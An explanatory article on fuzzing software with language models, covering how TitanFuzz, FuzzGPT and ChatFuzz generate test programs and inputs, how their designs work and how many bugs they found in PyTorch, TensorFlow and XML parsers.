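# Language models that write test inputs for finding software bugs: TitanFuzz, FuzzGPT, ChatFuzz and what zero-shot inputs add

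## What is fuzzing, and why are programs and structured text hard to generate?

Fuzzing is a method of testing software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The program that does this is called a fuzzer, and the software or processor under test is its target. Traditional tests check that a program gives the expected output for a given input. Hodován and Kiss (2026) explain in *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* that fuzzing checks whether the program copes with arbitrary and unexpected inputs. The method has worked very well on software that reads compact formats, such as media files and network packets. It works less well when the input must be a whole program or structured text such as XML, SQL or JavaScript, because nearly all random inputs are invalid and the target rejects them immediately. Since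 late 2022, researchers have tried to get around this problem by prompting large language models to write the inputs.

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a run revealed a bug. The simplest oracle checks for a crash, but it misses bugs that make a program give a wrong answer and keep running. Differential testing catches some of these bugs by running the same input on two or more implementations and treating an unexplained difference as a possible bug. *Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example from the fuzzer COMFORT, which produced a JavaScript program that extracts the name from the string "Name: Albert" but leaves the length to extract undefined. Under the language standard the result is "Albert", but the Rhino engine returned an empty string without crashing.

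A bug is a fault in software, such as one that makes a function return the wrong substring. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to break a security property, for instance to read memory that should stay private. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to cause a breach. A fuzzer finds inputs that make the target misbehave, but someone still has to work out whether the bug is a vulnerability and whether the input is an exploit.

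### The greybox loop

Fuzzers differ in how much information they have about the target. A blackbox fuzzer has only the inputs and the visible outputs, while a whitebox fuzzer analyses the code itself. Greybox fuzzers sit in between: small probes, which the tester compiles into the target, record the code that each input reaches. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made this approach popular, and AFL++ is its maintained successor. Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, write the loop out as an algorithm, which in plain words runs like this:

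1. The user supplies some starting inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes a seed from the queue.
3. It makes many mutated copies by flipping bits, overwriting bytes with random or extreme values, or splicing in parts of other seeds.
4. It runs the target on each copy and records the edges, which are the jumps the run made from one block of code to another.
5. If the run failed, the fuzzer saves the copy as a possible bug. If the run reached a new edge, the copy joins the queue as a seed. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.
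6. The fuzzer returns to step 2 until the time runs out.

Step 5 lets the search build on its own results. A mutant that gets past one more check in the target becomes the starting point for the next round. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, new seeds do not automatically replace the old ones, so the search can follow several unrelated features of a format at once. The search is still brute force, and an analysis of AFL by Böhme and colleagues, reviewed in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), found that the tool concentrates on paths that are easy to reach, whereas vulnerabilities often sit in error-handling code that rarely runs.

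Step 3 works poorly on structured formats. A program that reads XML usually checks the document's form with a parser before running its core logic. The parser requires every element to have a closing tag, tag names to match in case, elements to nest properly inside a single root element, and attribute values to be in quotation marks. If a mutation changes one letter in an opening tag, the tag no longer matches its closing tag and the parser rejects the file. To repair the damage, a second random overwrite must put the same new letter in the corresponding position of the closing tag. In a 100-byte file, with 256 possible values for each byte, the chance of this is one in 25,600. Padhye and colleagues give `<a b>ac&#84;a>` as a typical input that AFL saves in this situation. AFL kept it because it reached new code, but that code was the routine that reports unmatched tags.

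Hu, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Augmenting Greybox Fuzzing with Generative AI*, inspected the seeds that AFL++ generated in two hours for libxml2, an XML parsing library, and found that 0.82% were valid XML. For SymSan, a whitebox tool, the share was 16.93%. This short comparison covers one parser and serves to motivate the paper's own fuzzer, ChatFuzz. Invalid seeds can also be useful, since bugs in the parser itself often need a malformed document to trigger them. Hu and colleagues note that exploring all of libxml2 takes both valid and invalid input.

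Good seeds also make the problem less severe. Hodován and Kiss ran several fuzzers for 48 hours on JerryScript, a JavaScript engine. Plain AFL++ started from 256 test programs from the engine's test suite. It reached more code than a version of AFL++ with a grammar-based mutator that could not read those tests and had to generate its own seeds. A second grammar-based mutator, which could read the tests, reached more code than either. Byte-level mutation can evidently reach much of a JavaScript engine's code if it starts from seeds that people have already structured.

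### Grammars and templates

The older solution is a grammar-based generator, which builds inputs from a written description of the format's rules. One rule for JavaScript, for example, defines an `if` statement as the word `if`, an expression in parentheses and another statement. The generator picks a rule, then picks rules for each of its parts, and continues until only literal text remains. Grammarinator, the tool behind the winning mutator on JerryScript, turns a grammar into a program with one method per rule. The methods build a tree, with limits on its depth and size to stop it growing forever. Its leaves, read from left to right, form the test input. Mutation then swaps, deletes or repeats whole branches, which keeps the result grammatical.

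Template-based generators fill or vary a fixed pattern, such as one library call with changed arguments. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the language-model fuzzer TitanFuzz, describes several that test deep-learning libraries. FreeFuzz collects working calls from open-source code and makes small changes to them, such as replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones. Its tests run reliably but stay close to existing calls, and because each test contains a single call, it cannot expose a bug that depends on a sequence of calls. Muffin builds whole neural networks from predefined structures, but people have to write the input and output restrictions for every function it uses.

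A common complaint about rule-based generation is that it requires this kind of manual work. In *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) called grammar-based fuzzing the most effective technique then known for complex structured formats, but they also called writing grammars laborious and error-prone. Public collections now hold several hundred ready-made grammars, which reduces this work, but a grammar that is good for parsing code can be poor for generating it. The public JavaScript grammar defines an identifier as any string of permitted characters, so a random generator that follows it will rarely produce the name of a built-in function. Hodován and Kiss had to add a list of such names by hand.

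### Why valid syntax is not enough

A grammatical input can still be meaningless. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Input Fragments* points out that Java's grammar does not capture the rule that a program must declare a variable before using it. Padhye and colleagues measured how much such constraints matter for Apache Maven, a build tool that reads project descriptions as XML. Their generator produced only well-formed XML, but just 0.09% of the documents also met Maven's content requirements, and the rest did not reach its core logic.

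Generated C programs must also avoid behaviour that the language standard leaves open. Two correct compilers can disagree on a program that contains it, which makes the program useless for differential testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 standard, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 more points on which a compiler may choose freely. Their generator, Csmith, grew to 40,000 lines of code, and most of its complexity comes from the analysis needed to avoid both.

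For a deep-learning library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the input is a Python program that calls the library's functions on tensors, which are arrays of numbers whose shapes have to fit together. A 3×4 matrix can multiply a 4×2 matrix but not a 3×2 one, although both versions are valid Python. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on TitanFuzz's successor FuzzGPT, gives an example of a constraint that is much harder to satisfy. The function `torch.nn.Fold` assembles an image from overlapping patches, and the last dimension of its input must equal the number of positions a patch can take, which depends on the image size, patch size, step, padding and spacing. With 2×2 patches moving one cell at a time over a 4×5 image without padding, there are 3 × 4 = 12 positions, so the dimension must be 12. Python's dynamic typing adds to the difficulty,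 because a tool often cannot tell from a function's definition what kind of argument the function takes.

Studies define a "valid" input differently. In general, it is one that the target accepts, such as a well-formed document for an XML parser. The TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT papers count a program as valid if it runs without an exception and calls the intended function at least once, which is a much harder test than parsing. A 30% validity rate under that definition may be more impressive than 80% under a purely syntactic one.

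Researchers had been working on these constraints for a decade before TitanFuzz. Csmith used hand-written rules and found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. Holler, Herzig and Zeller (2012), in *Fuzzing with Code Fragments*, reused existing code. Their tool LangFuzz combined a grammar with fragments of programs, some of which had caused failures before, and found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter within three months. Learn&Fuzz introduced neural networks. Godefroid and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes text one character after another, on about 63,000 objects from PDF files and used the objects it generated to test the PDF parser of Microsoft's Edge browser. They found one bug, during a run of nearly five days, though Microsoft had already fuzzed that parser for months and fixed the bugs it found. Similar networks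 followed for other targets, including DeepSmith for OpenCL compilers and Montage for JavaScript engines. COMFORT later used GPT-2, a general language model, which Ye and colleagues trained further on 140,000 JavaScript programs. About 80% of its output was syntactically correct, 2.6 times DeepSmith's rate, and 200 hours of testing on ten engines found 158 distinct bugs, 109 of them new. GPT-2 generated the programs, but COMFORT chose argument values likely to expose bugs using rules that a separate program had extracted from the JavaScript standard.

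### Measuring what the inputs reach

Bugs are rare, so most comparisons between fuzzers use coverage, the amount of the target's code that a set of inputs exercises. A fuzzer cannot find a fault in code it never reaches, though reaching the code does not guarantee finding the fault. Line coverage counts source lines. Edge coverage is finer and counts jumps between blocks of code. For example, if a program has an `if` block with no `else`, one input that enters the block can run every line without taking the jump that skips the block. Condition coverage, which matters for processors, counts the conditions in a hardware design that the tests have exercised.

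A tool's total coverage doesn't show how much it adds to another tool. Suppose tool A reaches 100 lines of code, tool B reaches 90, and 80 of those lines are reached by both. A reaches 20 lines that B misses, and B reaches 10 that A misses, so together they cover 110. Marginal coverage is the code that one set of inputs reaches and another does not. For someone who already runs A, the reason to also run B is the 10 lines it adds.

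Godefroid and colleagues compared two ways of adding errors to the PDF objects their network wrote. One replaced random bytes after the objects were written. The other, SampleFuzz, added errors during writing by sometimes choosing the least likely next character where the network had given another character a very high probability. SampleFuzz reached only 670 more machine instructions than the random method, out of about 567,000, but it reached 2,622 that the random method missed and missed 1,952 that the random method reached.

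The same experiments show that a fuzzer with a high validity rate is not necessarily a good one, because more valid files can cover less code. The setting that produced the most valid files, with up to 97% passing the parser, covered less code than a noisier setting, presumably because well-formed files seldom trigger error handling. SampleFuzz had the highest coverage in the final comparison, with a pass rate of 68%. That ranking is weak evidence, though, since the best and worst of the five methods differed by less than 1% in coverage.

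### Prompts, temperature and the meanings of "zero-shot"

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. The text it starts from is the prompt. In completion, the model continues from the end of the prompt, so if the prompt is a comment describing a test program, the model can write the program. In infilling, the model fills a gap in the middle of a text, using the text on both sides. TitanFuzz uses both completion, which suits writing new inputs, and infilling, which suits mutating existing ones.

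Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Choosing a temperature for fuzzing means balancing repeated inputs against invalid ones. Hu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on four programs. With their chat model, more than half of the files were duplicates at temperatures below 0.25, while the share of valid files fell as the temperature rose. Coverage improved most at 1.5 for the chat model and at 1.25 for a plain completion model, both above the default of 1.

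Researchers can adapt a general language model to a particular task in several ways. Fine-tuning, which Ye and colleagues used on GPT-2, continues the model's training on chosen examples and changes its weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and includes several worked examples of the desired output in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting includes no worked examples. In the strictest sense, the model writes a zero-shot input from a task description alone, with no example input, past bug or feedback from the program being tested. Such inputs show what the model contributes by itself, but the fuzzing literature does not consistently use the term in this sense.

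ChatFuzz's standard prompt includes a sample file and asks for another like it, so its inputs are not zero-shot in the strict sense. Hu and colleagues also tested prompts that name only the file format, and the inputs from those are zero-shot. TitanFuzz's first programs are also zero-shot, since they come from a description of the task and the function to call. TitanFuzz then mutates them and keeps the mutants that run successfully, which is feedback, so the later programs are not strictly zero-shot. The FuzzGPT paper calls the whole of TitanFuzz zero-shot because it involves no fine-tuning.

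FuzzGPT uses "zero-shot" most loosely. In its default "zero-shot" mode, the prompt contains the opening lines of a program that once triggered a bug, and the model finishes it. Another mode supplies the whole program and asks for an edit. Deng and colleagues use "few-shot" for prompts that show several complete examples of past bugs, so their zero-shot prompts still contain code from past bugs, but no worked examples. Only their ChatGPT variant, which uses no historical programs, comes close to the strict meaning of "zero-shot".

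## How does TitanFuzz get language models to write test programs?

TitanFuzz tests deep-learning libraries one function at a time, using two language models to write the test programs. Codex, a large model from OpenAI, writes a few complete programs that call the function. InCoder, a much smaller model, then repeatedly rewrites parts of those programs until time runs out. TitanFuzz runs the programs on two kinds of processor and flags a possible bug if the outputs differ. Deng and colleagues based the design on the idea that the models' training data already contains the knowledge that people had to write down for earlier tools. GitHub, an important source of that data, hosts more than 400,000 projects that use PyTorch or TensorFlow, so the training data includes many examples of tensors with compatible shapes.

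The PyTorch function `torch.mm`, which multiplies two matrices, is simple enough to follow through the whole system.

### The first programs

Codex's prompt is a Python comment that lists three tasks: import a particular version of the library, generate input data, and call the function. The third task includes the function's signature (its name and parameters). For `torch.mm`, the signature shows two required matrices and an optional argument for storing the result. A crawler collects the signatures from the library's documentation, so nobody has to write a prompt for each function. The prompt contains nothing else, so Codex's programs are zero-shot in the strict sense.

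TitanFuzz samples 25 programs per function at a temperature of 0.4, which is low enough that Codex mostly writes conventional code. Each program can have at most 256 tokens, so it may stop in the middle of a line. If it does, TitanFuzz deletes lines from the end until the rest is valid Python.

To find out which parts of the design matter, Deng and colleagues picked 100 functions at random from each library and averaged the results over five runs. The prompt's wording made a large difference. A prompt with only the third task produced far fewer valid programs than the full prompt and reached fewer functions, presumably because it did not lead Codex to create suitable data before calling the function. Replacing the signature with the bare function name also reduced the number of valid programs.

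### Filling in the gaps

The programs from Codex become the first seeds. TitanFuzz removes part of a seed, and InCoder fills the gap. InCoder can do this because of how its developers trained it: they cut random stretches out of texts and had the model predict the missing parts. Deng and colleagues illustrate the step with this program, which creates a 50×50 matrix of random numbers, copies it and multiplies the two:

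```
A = torch.rand(50, 50)
B = torch.clone(A)
C = torch.mm(A, B)
```

A mutation operator is a rule for where to put the gap. The table shows the main operators, with `____` marking the missing code.

| Operator | Program after masking | What InCoder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Last line becomes `C = torch.mm(____)` | The values that go into a call |
| Keyword | Last line becomes `C = torch.mm(A, B, ____=____)` | An optional setting, with its name and value |
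| Prefix | `____` replaces the first line | How the program prepares its data |
| Suffix | `____` follows the last line | What the program does with the result |
| Method | Last line becomes `C = torch.____(A, B)` | Which function receives the arguments |

Two further operators combine a prefix or suffix gap with an argument gap. Without the equals sign in the keyword operator, InCoder may add another ordinary argument instead of a named setting. Optional settings are worth trying because most tests leave them at their defaults. The method operator relies on an observation from DeepREL, an earlier fuzzer, that related functions often accept the same inputs, so data that suits one function may expose a bug in another.

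Random mutation would break most of these programs. For example, changing the first line to `torch.rand(50, 30)` would make the shapes incompatible, and `torch.mm` would raise an exception. InCoder can choose a shape that works because the later call to `torch.mm` is in its context. Even so, only about 20% of its unique programs for PyTorch functions were valid, compared with 59% of Codex's. For TensorFlow, the shares were 19% and 31%.

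InCoder makes up for this by generating more programs. It has 1.3 billion parameters and runs on the tester's machine, whereas Codex was only available through OpenAI's servers. On average, InCoder produced 92 different valid programs per PyTorch function, compared with 14 from Codex, and took 0.51 seconds per valid program, compared with 0.82 for Codex.

Removing the suffix operators reduced line coverage the most, by about 4% in both libraries. Removing the method or prefix operators reduced it by between 1% and 3%. This fits the idea that code after the call matters, since a wrong result may only become visible once the program uses it.

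### Choosing an operator with Thompson sampling

An operator that works well for one function may fail for another. For example, replacing the data-preparation line is fairly safe for a function that accepts any tensor but risky for one with strict shape rules. TitanFuzz therefore uses Thompson sampling to learn which operators work for each function while testing it. This method comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying out slot machines with unknown odds and using the best one so far.

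TitanFuzz counts each operator's successes and failures. A success is a program that runs and does not repeat an earlier one. The two counts define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Both counts start at 1, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. To choose an operator, TitanFuzz draws a random number from each operator's distribution and uses the operator with the highest draw.

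Suppose the suffix operator has produced 8 valid programs and 2 invalid ones. Its distribution changes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(9,3), with a mean of 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. This is lower than the observed success rate of 0.80 because the two starting counts move the estimate towards one half. If the only alternative is a method operator that TitanFuzz has not yet tried, still at Beta(1,1), its draw will be higher than the suffix operator's 25% of the time, and TitanFuzz will then choose it. If the method operator goes on to produce 1 valid program and 9 invalid ones, its distribution becomes Beta(2,10), with a mean of 0.17, and TitanFuzz will rarely choose it again. TitanFuzz resets the counts for each new library function.

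In the TensorFlow experiment, Thompson sampling produced 5,173 valid programs, almost twice the 2,612 from choosing operators at random, but covered only 1.5% more lines. For PyTorch, it produced 12.5% more valid programs and covered 2.4% more lines. Most of the additional programs evidently ran code that others had already reached. This is a weakness of the reward, which depends on whether a program is valid and new but not on whether it does anything new inside the library.

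### Choosing which program to change

TitanFuzz also has to decide which seed to mutate next. Unlike AFL++, it does not ask whether a mutant reached new code. It keeps every mutant that runs and ranks them all by a score that it calculates from the program's text:

score = *D* + *U* − *R*

*D* is the depth of the program's dataflow graph, which links each operation to the ones that use its result. The depth is the number of links in the longest chain. *U* is the number of different library functions the program calls. *R* is the number of library functions it calls repeatedly with the same inputs. Language models tend to write such repeated calls.

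In the three-line program above, the longest chain runs from `torch.rand` through `torch.clone` to `torch.mm` and has two links, so *D* = 2. The program calls three different functions and repeats none, so *U* = 3, *R* = 0 and the score is 5. If InCoder adds a line that takes the logarithm of `C`, the chain grows to three links and the number of functions to four, for a score of 7. If InCoder instead repeats the multiplication of `A` and `B`, *R* rises to 1 and the score falls to 4.

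TitanFuzz picks at random from the ten highest-scoring programs, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. The program with the logarithm is about seven times as likely to be picked as the original. Over many rounds, this produces longer programs that combine more functions.

Deng and colleagues compared the score with three simplified versions of it, with random choice, and with a coverage-guided rule that keeps only programs reaching new lines. The table shows how many different valid programs each method produced and how many lines they covered.

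| Rule | PyTorch programs | PyTorch lines | TensorFlow programs | TensorFlow lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* + *U* − *R* | 6,960 | 17,411 | 5,173 | 84,447 |
| *D* + *U* | 5,817 | 17,725 | 2,993 | 82,963 |
| *D* − *R* | 5,872 | 17,229 | 2,876 | 83,563 |
| *U* − *R* | 6,234 | 16,894 | 4,315 | 84,057 |
| Random | 7,288 | 16,674 | 3,274 | 83,440 |
| Coverage-guided | 5,098 | 16,715 | 3,210 | 83,030 |

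The full score covered 4.2% more PyTorch lines and 1.7% more TensorFlow lines than the coverage-guided rule. That is surprising, given how well coverage feedback works for greybox fuzzers. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the time spent recording coverage, which leaves less for generating programs, and the coverage-guided version did produce fewer of them. The lost time matters more because the budget was only a minute per function. The differences are also small, and the table gives averages without showing how much the runs varied. For PyTorch, the version without the penalty for repetition did better than the full score.

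Despite this result, coverage feedback may well be useful to a language model. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, a later fuzzer in which one model summarises what the last test reached and another uses the summary to write the next. FUEL reached 96,405 lines of PyTorch with coverage feedback and 90,540 without it. Each version ran for 1,000 rounds regardless of how long they took, so the time spent measuring coverage did not reduce the number of rounds. In TitanFuzz's one-minute runs, collecting coverage may well have taken too much time to be worthwhile.

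### Comparing CPU and GPU

To detect bugs, TitanFuzz runs each program on a CPU and on a GPU. The libraries have separate code for the two, but both should give the same answer. TitanFuzz records all the program's variables, including intermediate results, and flags any value that differs between the two runs by more than a set tolerance. It also flags crashes, such as segmentation faults, which occur when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use.

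Free-form programs can make small differences visible. The function `torch.clamp` limits numbers to a given range, and its CPU version failed to turn negative zero into positive zero. Directly comparing the CPU and GPU outputs would miss this, because the two zeros count as equal. One of TitanFuzz's programs then divided 1 by the result, which gave minus infinity on the CPU and plus infinity on the GPU.

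A difference between the two processors is not always a bug, though. They may round numbers differently, which is why the oracle needs a tolerance, or the libraries' developers may have left some behaviour unspecified. For example, TitanFuzz found that `right_shift`, which moves the binary digits of a number to the right, gave different results on the CPU and the GPU when a negative value was involved. The developers rejected the report, replying that the two versions use different low-level shift operations, so the result for negative values depends on the implementation. The documentation did not mention this. TitanFuzz has no equivalent of the analysis Csmith uses to avoid such cases in C, so someone has to check its reports by hand.

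Developers rejected 8 of TitanFuzz's 65 reported bugs, but this is a poor measure of how often the oracle raises false alarms, because researchers can discard obvious ones before reporting bugs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* that TitanFuzz produces many false positives in practice. One cause is programs that generate random data, since two runs can then differ even if the library works correctly.

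The oracle also misses any error that is the same on the CPU and GPU. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer, TransFuzz, uses old bug reports to design a separate check for each test. It found 31 bugs in PyTorch that cause wrong behaviour without a crash, and a CPU/GPU comparison could have detected only one of them. TransFuzz was designed to find such bugs, so the share that TitanFuzz's oracle misses may be lower overall.

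### The bugs

For the bug search, Deng and colleagues raised the time limit to four minutes per function and tested PyTorch 1.12 and TensorFlow 2.10. TitanFuzz detected 65 bugs, 37 in PyTorch and 28 in TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 53, of which 19 were crashes and 34 were wrong results. Of the confirmed bugs, 41 were previously unknown, and developers had fixed 8 of these by the time the paper appeared. In the abstract of the conference version, presented in July 2023, the number of previously unknown bugs is 44 and the total is still 65.

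The older fuzzers that test individual functions could find only 9 of the 53 confirmed bugs, and those that build whole neural networks could find none. A bug in `torch.histc` shows why. This function sorts numbers into histogram bins, and its CPU version wrongly counted NaN values in the first bin. NaN ("not a number") is the result of an impossible calculation, such as the logarithm of a negative number. TitanFuzz's program generated random numbers, took their logarithms and passed the results to `torch.histc`. The negative numbers became NaN, so the CPU and GPU histograms differed. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority because the function returned a wrong histogram without warning.

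This program is ordinary enough that a data scientist could write it by accident, but FreeFuzz would have missed the bug because each of its tests makes only one library call. It would also have missed a PyTorch bug in which a GPU calculation lost NaN values. That bug appeared only when the program took a logarithm and computed a matrix exponential in a single expression, not when it passed in a tensor of logarithms it had already computed.

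Other bugs depended on Python code around the library call. One TitanFuzz program loaded a dataset and repeatedly grouped its entries into batches in a `for` loop until a number overflowed. This crashed TensorFlow, which should have raised an exception that the program could handle. TitanFuzz found another bug because Codex could write a working call to a rarely used function, `ParallelDynamicStitch`. The older tools had no example of its use, so they never reached it. The function's CPU version could read outside its allotted memory, and TensorFlow's developers labelled the bug a security vulnerability.

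Codex's zero-shot programs exposed 10 of the 53 confirmed bugs without any mutation, although they alone reached about 95% of the code that the full system covered. The other 43 bugs were found only with InCoder's changes. This may be partly because InCoder produced several times as many valid programs, but it also suggests that running a line of code once is often not enough to expose a fault in it, since the fault may appear only with an unusual value or combination of calls.

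### What became of TitanFuzz

Codex and InCoder date from 2021 and 2022, so these results do not indicate what current models can do. Codex is no longer available. An OpenAI email quoted in the developer forum thread *Who is still using Codex?* described it as a free limited beta that had begun in 2021 and would end on 23 March. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists `code-davinci-002`, the version TitanFuzz used, twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and January 2024. OpenAI never released the model itself, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments exactly. They can run the rest of the system, whose files are public as *ISSTA2023 Artifact for "Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Fuzzers"* (2023).

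Researchers have since used TitanFuzz mainly as a baseline for newer tools. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) considered InCoder outdated. After consulting TitanFuzz's developers, they replaced it with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. TitanFuzz then covered more code, produced a higher share of valid programs and found more bugs than in its original configuration, so its design can evidently benefit from better models.

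It is less clear whether TitanFuzz still finds bugs in newer versions of the libraries. Using it with the newer model, Qin and colleagues found one distinct crash in PyTorch 2.7 and 13 in TensorFlow 2.19. Their own tool, FlashFuzz, which uses a language model to connect each function to a conventional coverage-guided fuzzer, found 17 in PyTorch and 25 in TensorFlow. The tools had only one TensorFlow crash in common, so TitanFuzz found 12 that FlashFuzz missed.

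TitanFuzz did worse in other comparisons. *May the Feedback Be with You!* ran five tools for 24 hours on library builds from February 2025. TitanFuzz had the highest line coverage on both libraries but detected no new bugs, while FUEL covered slightly less and detected ten. All the tools used FUEL's oracle, so the runs tested TitanFuzz's programs but not its CPU/GPU comparison. On PyTorch 2.6, Zhang and colleagues found no crashes and one CPU/GPU difference with TitanFuzz, and 25 crashes with TransFuzz. Where possible, they added the functions in which TransFuzz had found bugs to the other tools' targets. This gave TitanFuzz a chance to find the same bugs, but it also centred the comparison on functions where TransFuzz had already succeeded.

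One likely reason for the decline is that developers have fixed many of the bugs TitanFuzz can find, and later fuzzers have searched the same functions. Zhang and colleagues also point to its random mutations, which search an enormous number of combinations without information about where bugs are likely. Their tool and FUEL use more information about the target, either old bug reports or the results of earlier tests.

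Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClozeMaster*, also mask code and have a model fill the gap, but they use the technique to test compilers for the programming language Rust. Their tool takes programs mostly from old bug reports and the official test suite, removes the code between a pair of brackets and has a model write a replacement. They reported 37 bugs in two compilers, and developers confirmed 27 of the bugs and fixed 10.

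ClozeMaster starts from existing Rust code instead of asking a model to write the first programs, because Gao and colleagues found that open models mostly produced meaningless or invalid Rust when they had no code to work from. They attribute this to a shortage of examples, since Rust makes up less than 5% of the training data of InCoder and of StarCoder, another code model of that period. TitanFuzz had the advantage of testing two of the most popular libraries in one of the most popular languages. Newer models may write better Rust, but the same problem could arise with any format that is rare in a model's training data.

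## How does FuzzGPT steer a model towards unusual programs?

Deng and colleagues built FuzzGPT to address a weakness they saw in TitanFuzz, their earlier tool. A language model tends to write code like the code in its training data, and most public PyTorch and TensorFlow code uses the libraries in ordinary ways. TitanFuzz can therefore write programs that run, but many of them repeat what developers already do and are unlikely to reach code that normal use has left untested.

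*Large Language Models are Edge-Case Generators* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the FuzzGPT paper, gives an old PyTorch bug as an example. People normally call the affected function with two tensors that hold the same type of number, and the bug appeared only when the types differed. A model's training data contains few programs like that, so the model seldom writes one on its own. FuzzGPT gives the model old programs that triggered bugs, which makes it more likely to write similarly unusual code.

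Older tools that reuse failing code, such as LangFuzz, need hand-built methods for fitting the fragments into a new program, for example when a fragment uses a variable that the program never declares. FuzzGPT leaves these repairs to the model.

### The collection of old bugs

FuzzGPT's code snippets come from GitHub, where users report bugs in the two libraries and developers propose fixes. A crawler took the code that reproduces each bug from reports linked to an accepted or pending fix. It also took code from the messages that accompany fixes, since some have no separate report. Deng and colleagues then removed error messages and dropped any snippet that was not valid Python or was longer than 256 tokens. This left 1,750 snippets for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow, whose developers propose fewer fixes and rarely include code in the accompanying messages.

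FuzzGPT tests one function at a time, so each snippet needs a label naming the faulty function. For a bug report titled "Tensor.apply_ fails", the right label is `torch.Tensor.apply_`. Most snippets call several functions, and the report may not identify the faulty one. Deng and colleagues labelled six snippets by hand and put them in a prompt with the titles of their bug reports. Codex then labelled the rest at temperature 0, which makes it give its most probable answer. On a random sample of 100 PyTorch snippets, Codex's labels had a precision of 76%.

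Codex's error rate of one in four when labelling snippets does little harm. For the published version, Deng and colleagues also labelled each snippet with a random choice from the functions it calls, which was right only 26% of the time. They fine-tuned one model on each set of labels and tested both on 50 PyTorch functions. Programs from the model trained on Codex's labels covered 24,421 lines, and those from the model trained on random labels covered 23,468, or 4% fewer. A wrong label still names a function the snippet calls, so the model still learns to write programs that call the function it is given.

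Without fine-tuning, the same model covered 22,917 lines, and 10.17% of its programs were valid, about half the share after fine-tuning. This baseline is uncertain because the paper gives the same figures, including the number of programs, for a separate test of zero-shot prompts, and its discussion of that test refers to Codex, a different model.

### Three ways to use the collection

FuzzGPT has three main variants, each of which generates 100 programs per library function.

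The few-shot variant, FuzzGPT-FS, is the default. Its prompt contains six random old bugs, each with the function's name, the title of the bug report as a description, and the code. The prompt ends with the name of the function to test, and Codex completes it. FuzzGPT builds ten such prompts per function, drawing new examples for each, and samples ten programs from each prompt. Coverage was by far the lowest with no examples and rose at first as examples were added, but fell again when there were too many. Deng and colleagues suspect that a long list of old bugs distracts the model or makes it less inventive.

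FuzzGPT-ZS gives Codex the opening lines of one old program, under a comment stating that the code reveals a bug in the function under test, and has Codex finish the program. The old program usually concerned a different function, so Codex has to fit the function under test into unrelated code. However, the opening lines may already contain something rare, such as a NaN value or a tensor with an odd shape. The editing mode, which gives Codex the whole program, did worse than completion. Only 20 of its 1,609 programs were valid, and it covered a quarter fewer lines.

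FuzzGPT-FT fine-tunes a model instead. Since that requires access to the weights, it uses CodeGen, an open model, in a version with 6 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained a separate copy for each library, with ten passes over its snippets. Each training text has the same format as a few-shot example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(*t*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

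Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, *t*ᵢ. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one given 90% adds only 0.11. After training, the prompt needs only the name of a function, and the model can draw on everything it learned from the collection instead of six examples. But every new library needs its own snippets and training run.

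All three FuzzGPT variants sample at a temperature of 0.8, whereas TitanFuzz used 0.4 for its first programs. Some of the programs' unusual features may therefore come from the higher temperature rather than from the old bugs.

### Describing the bug before writing the code

In the few-shot and fine-tuned variants, the model first writes a short description of a possible bug and only then the program. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out an intermediate step before its final answer. The probability of a particular description *d* followed by a particular program *c* is

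P(*d*, *c*) = P(*d*) × P(*c* | *d*)

where both factors also depend on the prompt. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of describing a crash on empty tensors, and a 60% chance of then writing a program that creates one. That route alone produces such a program in 3% of attempts, even if the model would almost never write one when asked directly for code. Another attempt may start from a different description and lead to a different kind of program.

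In one example, the model wrote that there might be a "buffer sharing issue" when copying an array from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, to TensorFlow. It then wrote a program that copies an array and changes one number in the original. The copy should have stayed the same, as it did on a GPU, but on a CPU it changed too. Deng and colleagues argue that TitanFuzz could not have triggered this bug, because an ordinary program has little reason to copy an array and then alter the original just to check the copy.

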